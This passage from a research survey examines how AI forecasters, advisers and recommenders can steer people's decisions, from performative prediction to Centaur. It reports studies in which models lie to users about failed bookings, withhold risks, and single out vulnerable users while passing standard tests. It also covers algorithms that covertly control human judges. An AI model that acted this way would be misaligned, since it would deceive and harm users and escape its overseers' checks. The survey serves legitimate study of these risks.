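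### Accuracy as a reason to steer

Machine-learning researchers have studied this problem under the name *performative prediction*. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) define a performative prediction as one that influences the outcome it is meant to predict. If a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it predicts a high risk of default, the higher rate makes default more likely.

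Companies usually respond to such changes by retraining, or fitting the model again to newer data. With the turnout rule R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, a forecaster who starts at 40% and always repeats the latest result will announce 50%, then 55%, then 57.5%, approaching 60%. With the contrary drivers, a forecaster who starts at 80% will alternate between 20% and 80% forever. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on one model if small changes in the model cause sufficiently small changes in people's behaviour and certain other conditions hold. They call this model performatively stable, meaning that retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged.

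A performatively stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged, can differ from a performatively optimal one, which has the lowest error once its own influence on events counts. The difference matters for steering because a model can lower its error by making people's behavior more predictable. Suppose that a borrower's chance of default after a forecast of p is R(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, an unusually strong reaction. Retraining leads to 50%, the only forecast that matches the resulting default rate, and the average squared error there is 0.25. If the bank instead forecasts no risk and offers a cheap loan, the borrower defaults only 10% of the time, and the average error falls to 0.10. The error is also 0.10 if the bank forecasts certain default, because the borrower then defaults 90% of the time.

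The honest forecast is therefore the least accurate one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that this can happen, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that a forecaster who maximises a standard accuracy score will usually not report a fixed point. In the loan example, such a forecaster would choose one of the extremes, with no reason to prefer the one that leaves the borrower solvent.

Abram Demski wrote a short story about the same worry, "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019). *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* describes the story as being about a forecasting system that people set up to maximise accuracy, but which interferes with the world in ways they didn't intend. One danger in the story is that the system's answers will shape events. Another is that it will push people toward lives that are easier to predict, even miserable ones, since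 a miserable future could score well for accuracy if it were regular enough.

An ordinary learning program might not behave this way. A program trained only on old records can't raise its score by influencing events, since its forecasts can't change what has already happened. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways the behaviour could still arise. The program might compare possible forecasts by the score it expects from each, or it might learn from old records to seek a high score and continue to do so when its forecasts affect events.

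Forecasting the result of each option separately creates a new way to steer a decision-maker, even though it seems to avoid the problem. Hudson repeats an example from earlier work by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. An executive must choose between project A, which has a 50% chance of success, and project B, which has a 25% chance. The adviser knows both figures and is scored on how accurately it forecasts the project that goes ahead. B is easier to forecast because it will probably fail. So the adviser gives the true figure for B but says A has only a 20% chance, and the executive picks B. Nobody tests the false forecast for A, because A never goes ahead.

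The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the adviser gave to what happened. Under this score, the adviser averages −0.69 by being honest and −0.56 by telling the lie. Hudson proves that a competition between two advisers can remove the incentive to lie. Each receives its own score minus the other's, so choosing an easier project raises both scores equally and neither adviser gains. The main proof assumes that both advisers know the true probabilities.

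### Scoring an oracle when nobody reads its answer

Stuart Armstrong proposed a different remedy for *oracles*, AI systems that can only answer questions. An oracle can still affect the world through what people do with its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, suggest scoring an oracle only when nobody reads its answer:

1. Someone asks the oracle a question with a checkable answer, such as a company's profit next quarter.
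2. The oracle answers, and a random device decides whether to hide the answer. It does so only occasionally.
3. If the device hides the answer, no human ever sees it. An automatic system waits for the result and scores the oracle on its accuracy.
4. Otherwise the oracle receives a score of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

An oracle that is scored only on answers nobody reads can't raise its score by influencing readers, so its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. People who do read an answer may still change their behaviour because of it, but this influence isn't steering as defined here, because the oracle didn't choose the answer to produce that change.

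Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network and 26 fictional companies. When people could read a forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have made 6 without a public forecast made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. An accurate public forecast would have been 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones. The design gives up accuracy in public forecasts to remove the incentive to steer.

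It also restricts the questions people can ask. To ask whether a medical treatment works, they must test it in the cases where they don't see the oracle's answer. They also can't put the same question to a second oracle after hiding the first one's answer, because the first might then predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* adds that the protection depends on how the system internally represents the situation in which nobody reads its answer, and its trainers may not control that representation.

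### Newcomb's problem

The people in these examples react to a forecast they have heard or worked out. In Newcomb's problem, a person knows that someone has made a prediction about them but not what it is. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb.

There are two boxes. Box A contains $1,000, and Box B contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only Box B. A very reliable predictor has already forecast your choice, and it put the million in Box B only if it forecast that you would take only Box B.

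One argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in Box B or it isn't, so taking Box A as well gets you $1,000 more either way. Philosophers call this causal reasoning because it is based only on what your choice can cause. The opposing argument, from evidential reasoning, is that your choice is evidence of what the predictor did. People who take only Box B usually get $1 million, while those who take both usually get only $1,000. On this view, taking only Box B is better if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

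*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, by Aoi Naito and Hirokazu Shirado (March 2026), reports four experiments based on Newcomb's problem, with 1,305 participants. Box A held $1 and Box B held either $3 or nothing. The researchers told some participants that an AI had predicted their choice and filled Box B accordingly, and told others that a random device had filled it. They did not say how accurate the AI was, and no AI actually made a prediction.

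In the first experiment, 41% of those who believed an AI had predicted them left the dollar behind, compared with 26% in the random group. In the second, larger experiment, 42% to 45% of the AI groups left it, compared with 15.3% of the random groups. A short chat with a language model beforehand made no significant difference. Across the two experiments, the AI story multiplied the odds of leaving the dollar by 3.39. The share of people who left it rose by less than the odds did, a little under threefold in the second experiment.

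Evidential reasoning can explain only part of this. With these payoffs, leaving the dollar earns more on average than taking it only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, and participants in the second experiment's AI groups estimated its accuracy at about 62% on average. Those who left the dollar didn't have significantly more faith in the AI's accuracy than those who took it. Some may have liked the gamble, since people who were more willing to take risks were more likely to leave the dollar. Belief in free will had no measurable effect on the choice.

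Human predictors also produce the effect. In the third experiment, 303 people read hypothetical stories about a job interview, a mobile-data coupon and a freelancing platform. They made the choice equivalent to leaving the dollar in 10.6% of cases when no one had predicted their choice, 26.7% when an AI had, and 36.6% when a human expert had. The effect was somewhat larger for human experts, which suggests that people respond to a predictor's apparent authority, whatever kind of predictor it is. Naito and Shirado report that some participants found predictions more acceptable when they came from experts.

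The fourth experiment ran for five rounds and gave participants feedback after each. For one group, the supposed AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. As one would expect, more of them took both boxes as the rounds went on. This raised the AI's apparent accuracy from 50.7% to 59.2% across this group and a second group for whom it always predicted the opposite, although its predictions never changed. But 30.6% of the first group still left the dollar in the final round, twice the share in the second experiment's random groups.

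The experiments show that claiming to have predicted someone can change their choice in a known direction. An organisation could use such claims to steer people. But the stakes were a few dollars or imaginary, and more than half the participants took both boxes anyway.

### The intervener who waits

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility" (1969) describes a predictor who may never need to influence anyone. A man called Black wants another man, Jones, to do something, but would rather not intervene unless he has to. He watches Jones, and if he sees that Jones is about to decide otherwise, he will use threats, hypnosis or direct control of Jones's brain to make sure Jones does it. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wanted, and Black does nothing.

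Jones couldn't have done anything else. Frankfurt argued that Jones is still responsible, because Black's presence played no part in why he acted. If that is right, it disproves the common principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise.

Philosophers still disagree about the case. One objection is that Jones had a small alternative, because he could have begun to decide the other way and so forced Black to act. John Martin Fischer, who called this a "flicker of freedom", replied that it is too slight to explain why Jones is responsible. For example, if an involuntary twitch is enough to make Black act, Jones has hardly made a choice.

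Robert Kane and David Widerker developed a more troublesome objection, which concerns how Black knows when to step in. Black might rely on an early sign, such as a blush. If the sign guarantees what Jones will decide, something has already determined the decision, and people who think responsibility requires an undetermined choice won't accept that Jones is responsible. If the sign is merely reliable, Jones could still have done otherwise. Defenders of Frankfurt have answered with versions in which Black needs no early sign, or in which Jones's own decision and Black's backup process run side by side. Critics dispute whether those versions remove every alternative.

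Steering of this kind is also hard to detect in practice. Suppose an official would make the target decision 70% of the time without help, and an AI adviser can reliably predict and reverse the other 30%. The official then makes the target decision every time, but the adviser influences only three decisions in ten. An investigator who examined the other seven would find that the official acted for their own reasons and, if Frankfurt is right, was fully responsible. Only a comparison with similar decisions made without the adviser would reveal the 30-point difference.

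## Mathematical models and simulations of advisers that adapt to their users

An adviser that has learned how someone departs from its advice can correct for the departures. Susan Calvin explains the Machines this way, and Xu and Dean turned the idea into a mathematical model to ask how much control an algorithm could gain over a person's decisions just by making recommendations. Other researchers have simulated systems that nobody designed to steer people, but that learn to do it because their training rewards depend on how people react.

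### Controlling a judge who follows a fixed rule

Xu and Dean call the decision-maker a "judge", whether the job is sentencing or lending. Their model has three main quantities, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- m is the ideal decision, which the algorithm works out from everything in the file.
- n is the algorithm's recommendation.
- y is the judge's decision.

The judge considers only part of the file, x′, and so has a reason to consult the algorithm. The algorithm recommends n, and the judge's decision is y = g(n, x′). The target decision, m, is "ideal" in the view of whoever set up the algorithm. An honest algorithm recommends n = m, while a steering algorithm picks the n for which g(n, x′) = m.

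As an example of g, Xu and Dean use a formula that Richard Gonzalez and George Wu proposed in 1999 to describe how people distort probabilities:

g(n) = δn^γ / (δn^γ + (1 − n)^γ)

The formula is easier to follow in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 0.8 has odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The judge raises the odds in the recommendation to the power γ and multiplies the result by δ. In logarithms, this becomes

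log odds of y = log δ + γ × (log odds of n),

which is a straight line, so the formula is called "linear in log odds". A low γ means that the judge barely distinguishes between middling probabilities. A high δ means that the judge is lenient, and δ can vary with what the judge sees in the file.

The loan manager who treats a reported 80% as 67% has δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, so the manager takes the square root of the odds. An honest report of 80% has odds of 4. The square root is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 67%. To get the manager to act on odds of 4, the algorithm must report odds of 16, or a probability of 94%.

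If δ differs between groups, the algorithm has to give different recommendations for people who should get the same result. In another of Xu and Dean's examples, a judge deciding on pretrial release is more lenient toward women. To get a decision of 0.4 for both a woman and a man, the algorithm recommends 0.27 for her and 0.64 for him. An auditor who saw only the recommendations would conclude the algorithm was biased against women.

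The algorithm has *full control* in a case if some recommendation would lead the judge to the target decision. It always has full control over the log-odds judge if γ and δ are above zero, because the decision rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the recommendation does. A judge who never goes above 0.6 for a certain kind of defendant can't be steered to 0.8. But firm limits protect only against targets outside them, so a judge who gives every murderer a harsh sentence is still fully controllable if all the algorithm's targets for murderers are harsh too.

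### Learning the rule from honest advice

The algorithm needs g to steer the judge. Xu and Dean prove that it can learn g from past cases, even if all its past advice was truthful, provided the general form of the rule and the types of information the judge uses are known.

To estimate δ and γ, the algorithm needs two cases that look the same to the judge but received different recommendations. An honest algorithm will often produce such pairs, because it uses details that the judge ignores. Suppose two loan applicants look identical to the manager, and the algorithm truthfully reports probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. The manager acts as if they were 0.5 and 0.67. In the first case, the manager treated odds of 1 as odds of 1, so δ must be 1. In the second, the manager treated odds of 4 as odds of 2, so γ must be 0.5. With many kinds of applicant, the algorithm also needs records varied enough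 to separate the effects of different features.

A trial period in which the algorithm gives only honest advice, which a bank might sensibly require, could supply all the data the algorithm needs to control the manager afterwards.

### When the judge catches on

So far the judge has followed a fixed rule. Xu and Dean next consider a judge who knows what the algorithm is doing and wants a different result. Suppose a loan officer believes that one group deserves more credit and wants to double the odds for every applicant in it. For an applicant whose true value is 0.5, the algorithm's target is 0.5, but the officer wants 0.67. The two take turns adjusting to each other:

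| Turn | Who adjusts | Recommendation | Officer multiplies the odds by | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Officer, after honest advice | 0.50 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Algorithm | 0.33 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Officer | 0.33 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Algorithm | 0.20 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Officer | 0.20 | 8 | 0.67 |
| 6 | Algorithm | 0.11 | 8 | 0.50 |

The side that adjusted last gets its preferred decision, but the recommendations keep falling. After the algorithm has adjusted twelve times, it recommends about 0.0002 for this applicant and 0.002 for one whose true value is 0.9. If the officer's screen shows whole percentages, both appear as 0%. In the limit, the algorithm recommends 0 for everyone whose true value is below 1, and the officer gives the top decision to anyone with a recommendation above 0. The recommendations then no longer carry useful information, and the algorithm can no longer use them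 to control the officer's decisions.

If both sides foresee all this, they can choose their rules at the same time instead of taking turns. Xu and Dean analyse this version using a 1982 result by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel about *cheap talk*, meaning messages that carry no penalty for the sender and that the listener can't check. The algorithm can't use a different recommendation for every true value, because the judge would work out the value from the recommendation and decide as they liked. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own rule, the recommendation reveals only which of a few intervals contains the true value.

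For example, suppose the algorithm's target is the true value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the judge wants every decision to be 0.1 higher than that. The most informative equilibrium has only two messages, "below 0.7" and "above 0.7". After the low message, the judge adds 0.1 to the interval's average of 0.35 and decides on 0.45. After the high message, the same calculation gives 0.95. If the true value is exactly 0.7, both decisions miss the algorithm's target by 0.25. At any other value, the true message leads to the closer decision, so the algorithm would only move the decision further from its target by sending the false one.

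The two sides can communicate more when their aims are closer. If the judge wants decisions only 0.02 higher, five intervals are possible. If the gap is 0.25 or more, the algorithm can't communicate anything, and the judge makes the same decision in every case.

A suspicious judge can avoid being controlled, but loses most of the detail in the algorithm's advice. This result assumes that the judge knows exactly how the algorithm's aims differ from their own. Xu and Dean don't address how a judge would detect the manipulation. They warn of "accountability laundering", in which an algorithm's designers secretly control decisions that the judge is still accountable for.

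A person might instead try to mislead the algorithm while it is learning. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) simulates travellers in London who pretend to have different tastes to get better incentives for cycling or taking public transport. Pretending has no downside if the system identifies each traveller's type instantly, but under a more realistic procedure for working out their preferences, the travellers lose more by pretending than they gain. A judge would probably face a similar problem, since hiding how they decide from an algorithm that watches their real decisions means making some decisions they think are wrong.

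### What the judge knows and the algorithm doesn't

Xu and Dean assume that the algorithm knows the ideal decision exactly and that the judge's rule has no random variation from case to case. They treat their results as the limit of what an adviser could achieve in the best conditions.

They also assume that the judge has no relevant information that the algorithm lacks. This is a large assumption, because such information is one of the main reasons for keeping a human in charge. Suppose the loan manager hears that a big local employer is about to close, and marks down everyone who works there. An algorithm that wrongly treats this as bias will raise its reports for those applicants until the manager approves them again, cancelling the manager's most useful contribution to the decision.

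*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) models yes-or-no decisions by people who may have information the algorithm lacks. The algorithm can recommend yes, recommend no, or make no recommendation. People can respond in eight possible patterns, which fall into four types. Some people decide the same way regardless of the recommendation, some follow it, and some do the opposite. The rest make one decision if there is no recommendation and the other if there is one, whether it is yes or no. Someone could steer this last group just by choosing whether the algorithm makes a recommendation. A person's type can change from case to case depending on their private information, so an adviser that couldn't see that information would sometimes pick the wrong approach.

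### Rewards that depend on people

The algorithm in Xu and Dean's model steers people because someone gave it a target decision and a way of searching for it. A system trained on people's reactions can steer them without either. It can earn more reward by serving people better or by changing them so that they click more, approve more easily or become more predictable. The reward doesn't distinguish between these methods unless someone designs it to.

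A system that could earn more reward by changing its users doesn't always learn to do so. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the learning method doesn't respond to it. For example, a news recommender might get more clicks next month by changing its readers' interests now, but it may never learn to do this if its training rewards only the immediate click.

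Krueger and colleagues showed that changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the reward stays the same. In their game, a program either cooperates or defects in each round. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a whole point in the next round. A program that learns only from the current round's reward should defect, and programs trained in the ordinary way almost always did.

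The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Many of the resulting programs cooperated. A program that happened to cooperate in one round scored better in the next, so the procedure was more likely to copy it. Q-learning, a standard learning method, also led to persistent cooperation in three of five runs without any copying.

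Cooperation is undesirable here because it represents giving up reward now to change the situation for later, which is how a recommender could benefit from reshaping its audience. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner than ordinary training did, and it also changed readers' interests more. Some change was inevitable because the simulation made readers like a topic more after being shown it. For a given level of accuracy, population-based training changed readers more than ordinary training did above about 60% accuracy and less below it, so tests on a weak system might not have revealed the problem.

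*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose tastes drifted toward whatever they expected to see. Some tastes made users' choices less random, which made the users easier to engage. A recommender that used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement pushed users away from their original tastes and gathered them around one of these predictable ones. A recommender that maximised only immediate engagement had the same effect, but much more weakly.

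### Which preferences should count

If a system changes what people want, their later satisfaction is poor evidence that it has served them well. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a man called Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one he sees scores −100 by his own standards, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores +100. The total after three steps is +100, so a system that maximises Bob's approval over three or more steps will convert him. Bob ends up pleased with the service, so a satisfaction survey wouldn't reveal the problem.

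Most people would side with the original Bob. However, the same numbers could describe a coach who gets a reluctant client to enjoy exercise, and in that case most people would side with the client's later self. Carroll and colleagues argue that the mathematics alone may not identify whose standards should count. Somebody has to choose, and a designer who maximises approval at each moment has already chosen to count the changed person's approval.

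### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a language model learns from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and produced the ratings. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

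In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when told about it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about the trip so that the user would no longer want to book. In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation assumed that those who tried it enjoyed it and then gave better ratings, an assumption Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more of the simulated users went ahead.

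The most worrying result came from conversations that resembled therapy. The researchers made only 2% of the simulated patients vulnerable, meaning that they would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. A model that encouraged everyone would do badly with the other 98%. Instead, the model learned to identify the vulnerable patients from their background information and encouraged harmful behaviour only among them, even when that information didn't describe them as gullible.

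Average scores would hide this kind of targeting. On standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model. Written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either. When researchers let a similarly trained model write private notes before replying, the notes almost always justified its harmful replies as good for the user. Such notes may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

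Competition for an audience can produce similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Simulated customers, voters and readers chose one message from each pair, and the researchers trained the models on the chosen messages. After training, harmful content increased in most comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In the clearest case, the share of the Qwen model's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

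El and Zou describe this as a bargain in which models become more successful and less honest, but their figures fit that description only loosely. After one form of training on audience choices, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, while its win rate against the original model improved by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The Llama model won more readers after training, but its posts contained less disinformation than before.

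Telling a model that users will judge it seems to have much less effect than training it on their judgements. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested instructions such as "user satisfaction is your primary metric" in four tasks and found that they didn't change the models' behaviour in any of them. This finding doesn't apply to incentives built into a task's payoffs, which could still be harmful.

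### Approval from real users

Meta has trained a model on the reactions of real users. People can attach a heart emoji to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot, though only about one reply in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a program to predict which replies would get a heart, then combined its predictions with scores for helpfulness and safety to form the reward for a new version of the chatbot.

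Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictor's average score correlated closely (0.95) with the change in hearts that each version produced in live tests. When Meta randomly assigned users to different versions, the one trained most strongly on hearts received 28% more hearts than the baseline. Its tone was more positive and bubbly, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. A version trained less strongly on hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and lost less helpfulness, but its safety score fell about as much.

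Too much of this training led the model to end its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, so a goodbye is an easy way to get one. The predictor also tended to give justified refusals low scores, because users rarely reward a chatbot for saying no.

This is strong evidence that a company can predict and increase a particular reaction from the public. But giving a heart is a very small decision. Han and colleagues also kept the rewards for helpfulness and safety throughout, and they did not report the targeted deception that Williams and colleagues found in simulation.

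*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined a preference model of the kind used to train Anthropic's Claude. Such a model scores possible replies during training. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write several replies to each artificial prompt, then checked which replies the preference model favoured. It did not strongly favour replies that might weaken users' control over their own judgements. But the researchers warn that such training may not do enough to prevent those replies if the data mainly capture how satisfied people feel at the time.

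### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to reward only immediate reactions, so that training doesn't reward a system for changing people slowly. This doesn't stop quick forms of influence. Clickbait attracts clicks today but reduces trust later, so a system that learns only from today's clicks will use it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer time horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon can also make it worthwhile for a system to convert Bob, so no single horizon is safe for every kind of influence.

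Krueger and colleagues tried moving programs between copies of the same environment, so that if a program changed its environment, the next program there would get the benefit. In the cooperation game this brought behaviour almost back to normal, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The method didn't work well in the simulated news service.

A designer can also penalise changes in people's tastes. Carroll and colleagues did this in a 2022 simulation by rewarding the recommender for choices that users would have liked with their original tastes, and for those they would have liked with the tastes they'd have developed from random recommendations. The score by users' original tastes rose from −0.08 to 6.21. Engagement fell about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which was below the 5.71 of the recommender that maximised only immediate engagement. A company that earns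 money from engagement would have to give up some engagement for its users' benefit.

To apply such a penalty outside a simulation, the company would need to learn from records of past behaviour how different recommendations would change users' tastes. The same knowledge would help it steer users. The predictions can also make a recommender look better than it is. The sum of engagement and the two taste-based scores was 6.33 for the unpenalised recommender, but a learned model of the users estimated it at 8.91. The model still ranked the penalised recommender higher.

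Williams and colleagues added standard safety data to the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was. They also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

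A more basic approach is to change whose approval the training rewards. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of doing this and found a flaw in each:

| What the system maximises | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Approval at each moment | It pays to turn people into someone easier to please |
| Approval at the end | Earlier objections to the influence don't count |
| Approval by the person's original standards | The person can't change their mind, and may end up miserable |
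| Approval by the standards they would have developed without the system | The system can't help them improve on those standards |
| Approval at each moment, with no influence on their standards allowed | Often the system can do almost nothing |
| Immediate approval only | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Approval by one set of standards that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide what is correct |
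| Improvement by every set of standards the person might come to hold | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

An assistant trained only to meet a person's original standards can still change what that person wants, and then act against the new wants. Carroll and colleagues give an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry. He then finds that he hates it, but the assistant keeps pushing because the original Derek would have approved.

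The last and most cautious option in the table allows the system to influence someone only if every version of that person would prefer the result to having no system at all. This rule would prevent Bob's conversion, since the original Bob objects. It would also prevent the coach from getting a reluctant client to exercise if the client's current self would rather be left alone.

### What simulated users leave open

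Williams and colleagues used simulated users partly because testing the same training on real people would be expensive and could harm them. Their simulation shows that a common training method can teach a chatbot to find and exploit vulnerable users, if such users exist and can be identified from what they write. The researchers chose how many simulated users would reward the chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit, so the simulation can't show how many real people would do the same.

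Language models also behave differently from the people they simulate. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same set of tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, too similar to one another and too generous with praise, and they seldom showed realistic frustration. A system trained on their approval could therefore seem better at winning people over than it is, and the training could miss weaknesses that only real people have. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) found that simulated visitors to a website could fail to reproduce mistakes that large groups of real visitors made.

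Tests with simulated users can make AI assistants look better or worse than they are, so researchers can't correct the results by lowering every score. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that such tests overestimated assistants' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. It compared the simulated users with people in the United States, whom the researchers had expected the simulators to imitate best.

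A simulation can get the direction of an effect wrong. Giving people explicit control over their personal information can lead them to disclose more of it, a finding known as the control paradox. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports that some simulated users disclosed less when given this control. A designer who relied on those simulations would expect privacy controls to make people more careful, when they might lead people to disclose more.

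Some results also hold for real people. El and Zou asked participants to choose between product descriptions that their Llama model wrote before and after training. The participants preferred the later version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% from the simulated customers. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings taught language models to mislead the people checking their answers. That study involved real people, but the stakes were lower than in the simulated therapy conversations.

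## Laboratory tests of predicting and steering simple choices

In a laboratory task, researchers can control almost everything a participant sees and record every response, so they can test steering on real people instead of simulated ones. Most tasks are simple, such as pressing one of two buttons for a chance to win a cent. Some experiments measure how well a model predicts a participant's next choice. In others, a system uses such a model to steer the participant toward a target choice.

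### Centaur

Centaur is a language model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, made it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose model from Meta. They built a dataset called Psych-101 from records of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices, and rewrote each person's session as text. Each text gives the instructions, then lists what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. The researchers trained Llama to predict the key presses.

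To score a model, they took the probability it had given to each choice that a person actually made, and averaged the logarithms of those probabilities. Converted back into probabilities, the averages are:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
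| Familiar game with a new number of options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 19% | 15% | no model available |

For the first test, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. Those models used the same settings for every participant, while Centaur could adjust to a person's earlier choices, so the comparison may overstate Centaur's advantage.

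The second test replaced the spaceships in a well-known learning task with magic carpets. Centaur had trained on the original version, in which participants travel to planets by spaceship in search of treasure. The third test used a gambling game with three options, whereas Centaur had trained on similar games with two options or more than three. Another test used logical reasoning, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. Centaur's score on that test is low, although it depends partly on how many answers a question allows.

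Predicting a person's next choice is easier than simulating a whole session, in which the model must build on its own earlier predictions. Binz and colleagues had Centaur play one gambling game by itself, and it averaged 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that, on three tasks, the behaviour Centaur generates differs systematically from people's, even though it predicts their next choices accurately. The difference matters for steering because a system that plans several moves ahead has to simulate choices that nobody has made yet.

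### What the predictions depend on

People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, so their past key presses alone predict the next one fairly well. Several critics suspect that Centaur relies more on these patterns than on the task.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested this on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. In one condition, they deleted the instructions. In another, they replaced them with an instruction to answer "J" every time, which would have ruined the predictions of a model that followed it. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks in both conditions. When Liu and Ding deleted everything except the past choices, Centaur beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks. Centaur predicted better with the original text, so it was using some of the removed text.

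A model that used only past choices as input could predict well and still be useless for steering, because it would predict the same decision whatever the steering system's output.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) partly answers the critics. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and then, in 27 experiments, replaced what people had seen and won with placeholders but left their choices in place. This destroyed about 76% of what the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance, so these models, at least, use information about what people see and what happens to them.

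Oh and Gobet also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) could match one with 70 billion at predicting how new people would behave in familiar experiments. The larger models did better on 18 new experiments, but only three of the fourteen models with the extra training beat the best model without it. So predicting people's behavior in one well-documented task takes little computing power, but a model that can do this won't reliably predict behavior in a different task.

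Other critics deny that Centaur models human thinking at all. O'Grady (2025) reports complaints in *Science* that it can recall far more digits and react far faster than people can. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that predicting behaviour doesn't explain it, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) suggests that regularities hidden in the training data may account for part of Centaur's success.

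Someone who wants to steer people can tolerate the first two problems, as Asimov's Machine could. Hidden regularities are more serious, because a model that relies on quirks of an experiment may fail when the steering system changes the experiment.

### Predicting a particular person

Centaur learns about an individual only from that person's earlier choices in the same session. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested whether personal details would improve various language models' predictions. They assembled a larger collection, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants, and put a short interview before each session that gave the person's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results where available.

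The details made almost no difference, with an effect size (Cohen's d) between −0.02 and 0.02. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small. The effect was just as weak in studies of how behaviour changes with age, where knowing someone's age should help.

The same researchers found that turning a language model into a helpful assistant makes it worse at predicting people. The loss grew from d = 0.02 in Qwen2 to d = 0.16 in the later Qwen3.5. One likely reason is that developers train assistants to give correct answers, while people make mistakes. Training on human choices has the opposite effect. Centaur, which was trained this way, predicted people better than its base model even on tasks that were new to it (d = 0.28). So a chatbot that gives better answers than last year's isn't necessarily better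 at predicting what its users will do, unless developers train it for that.

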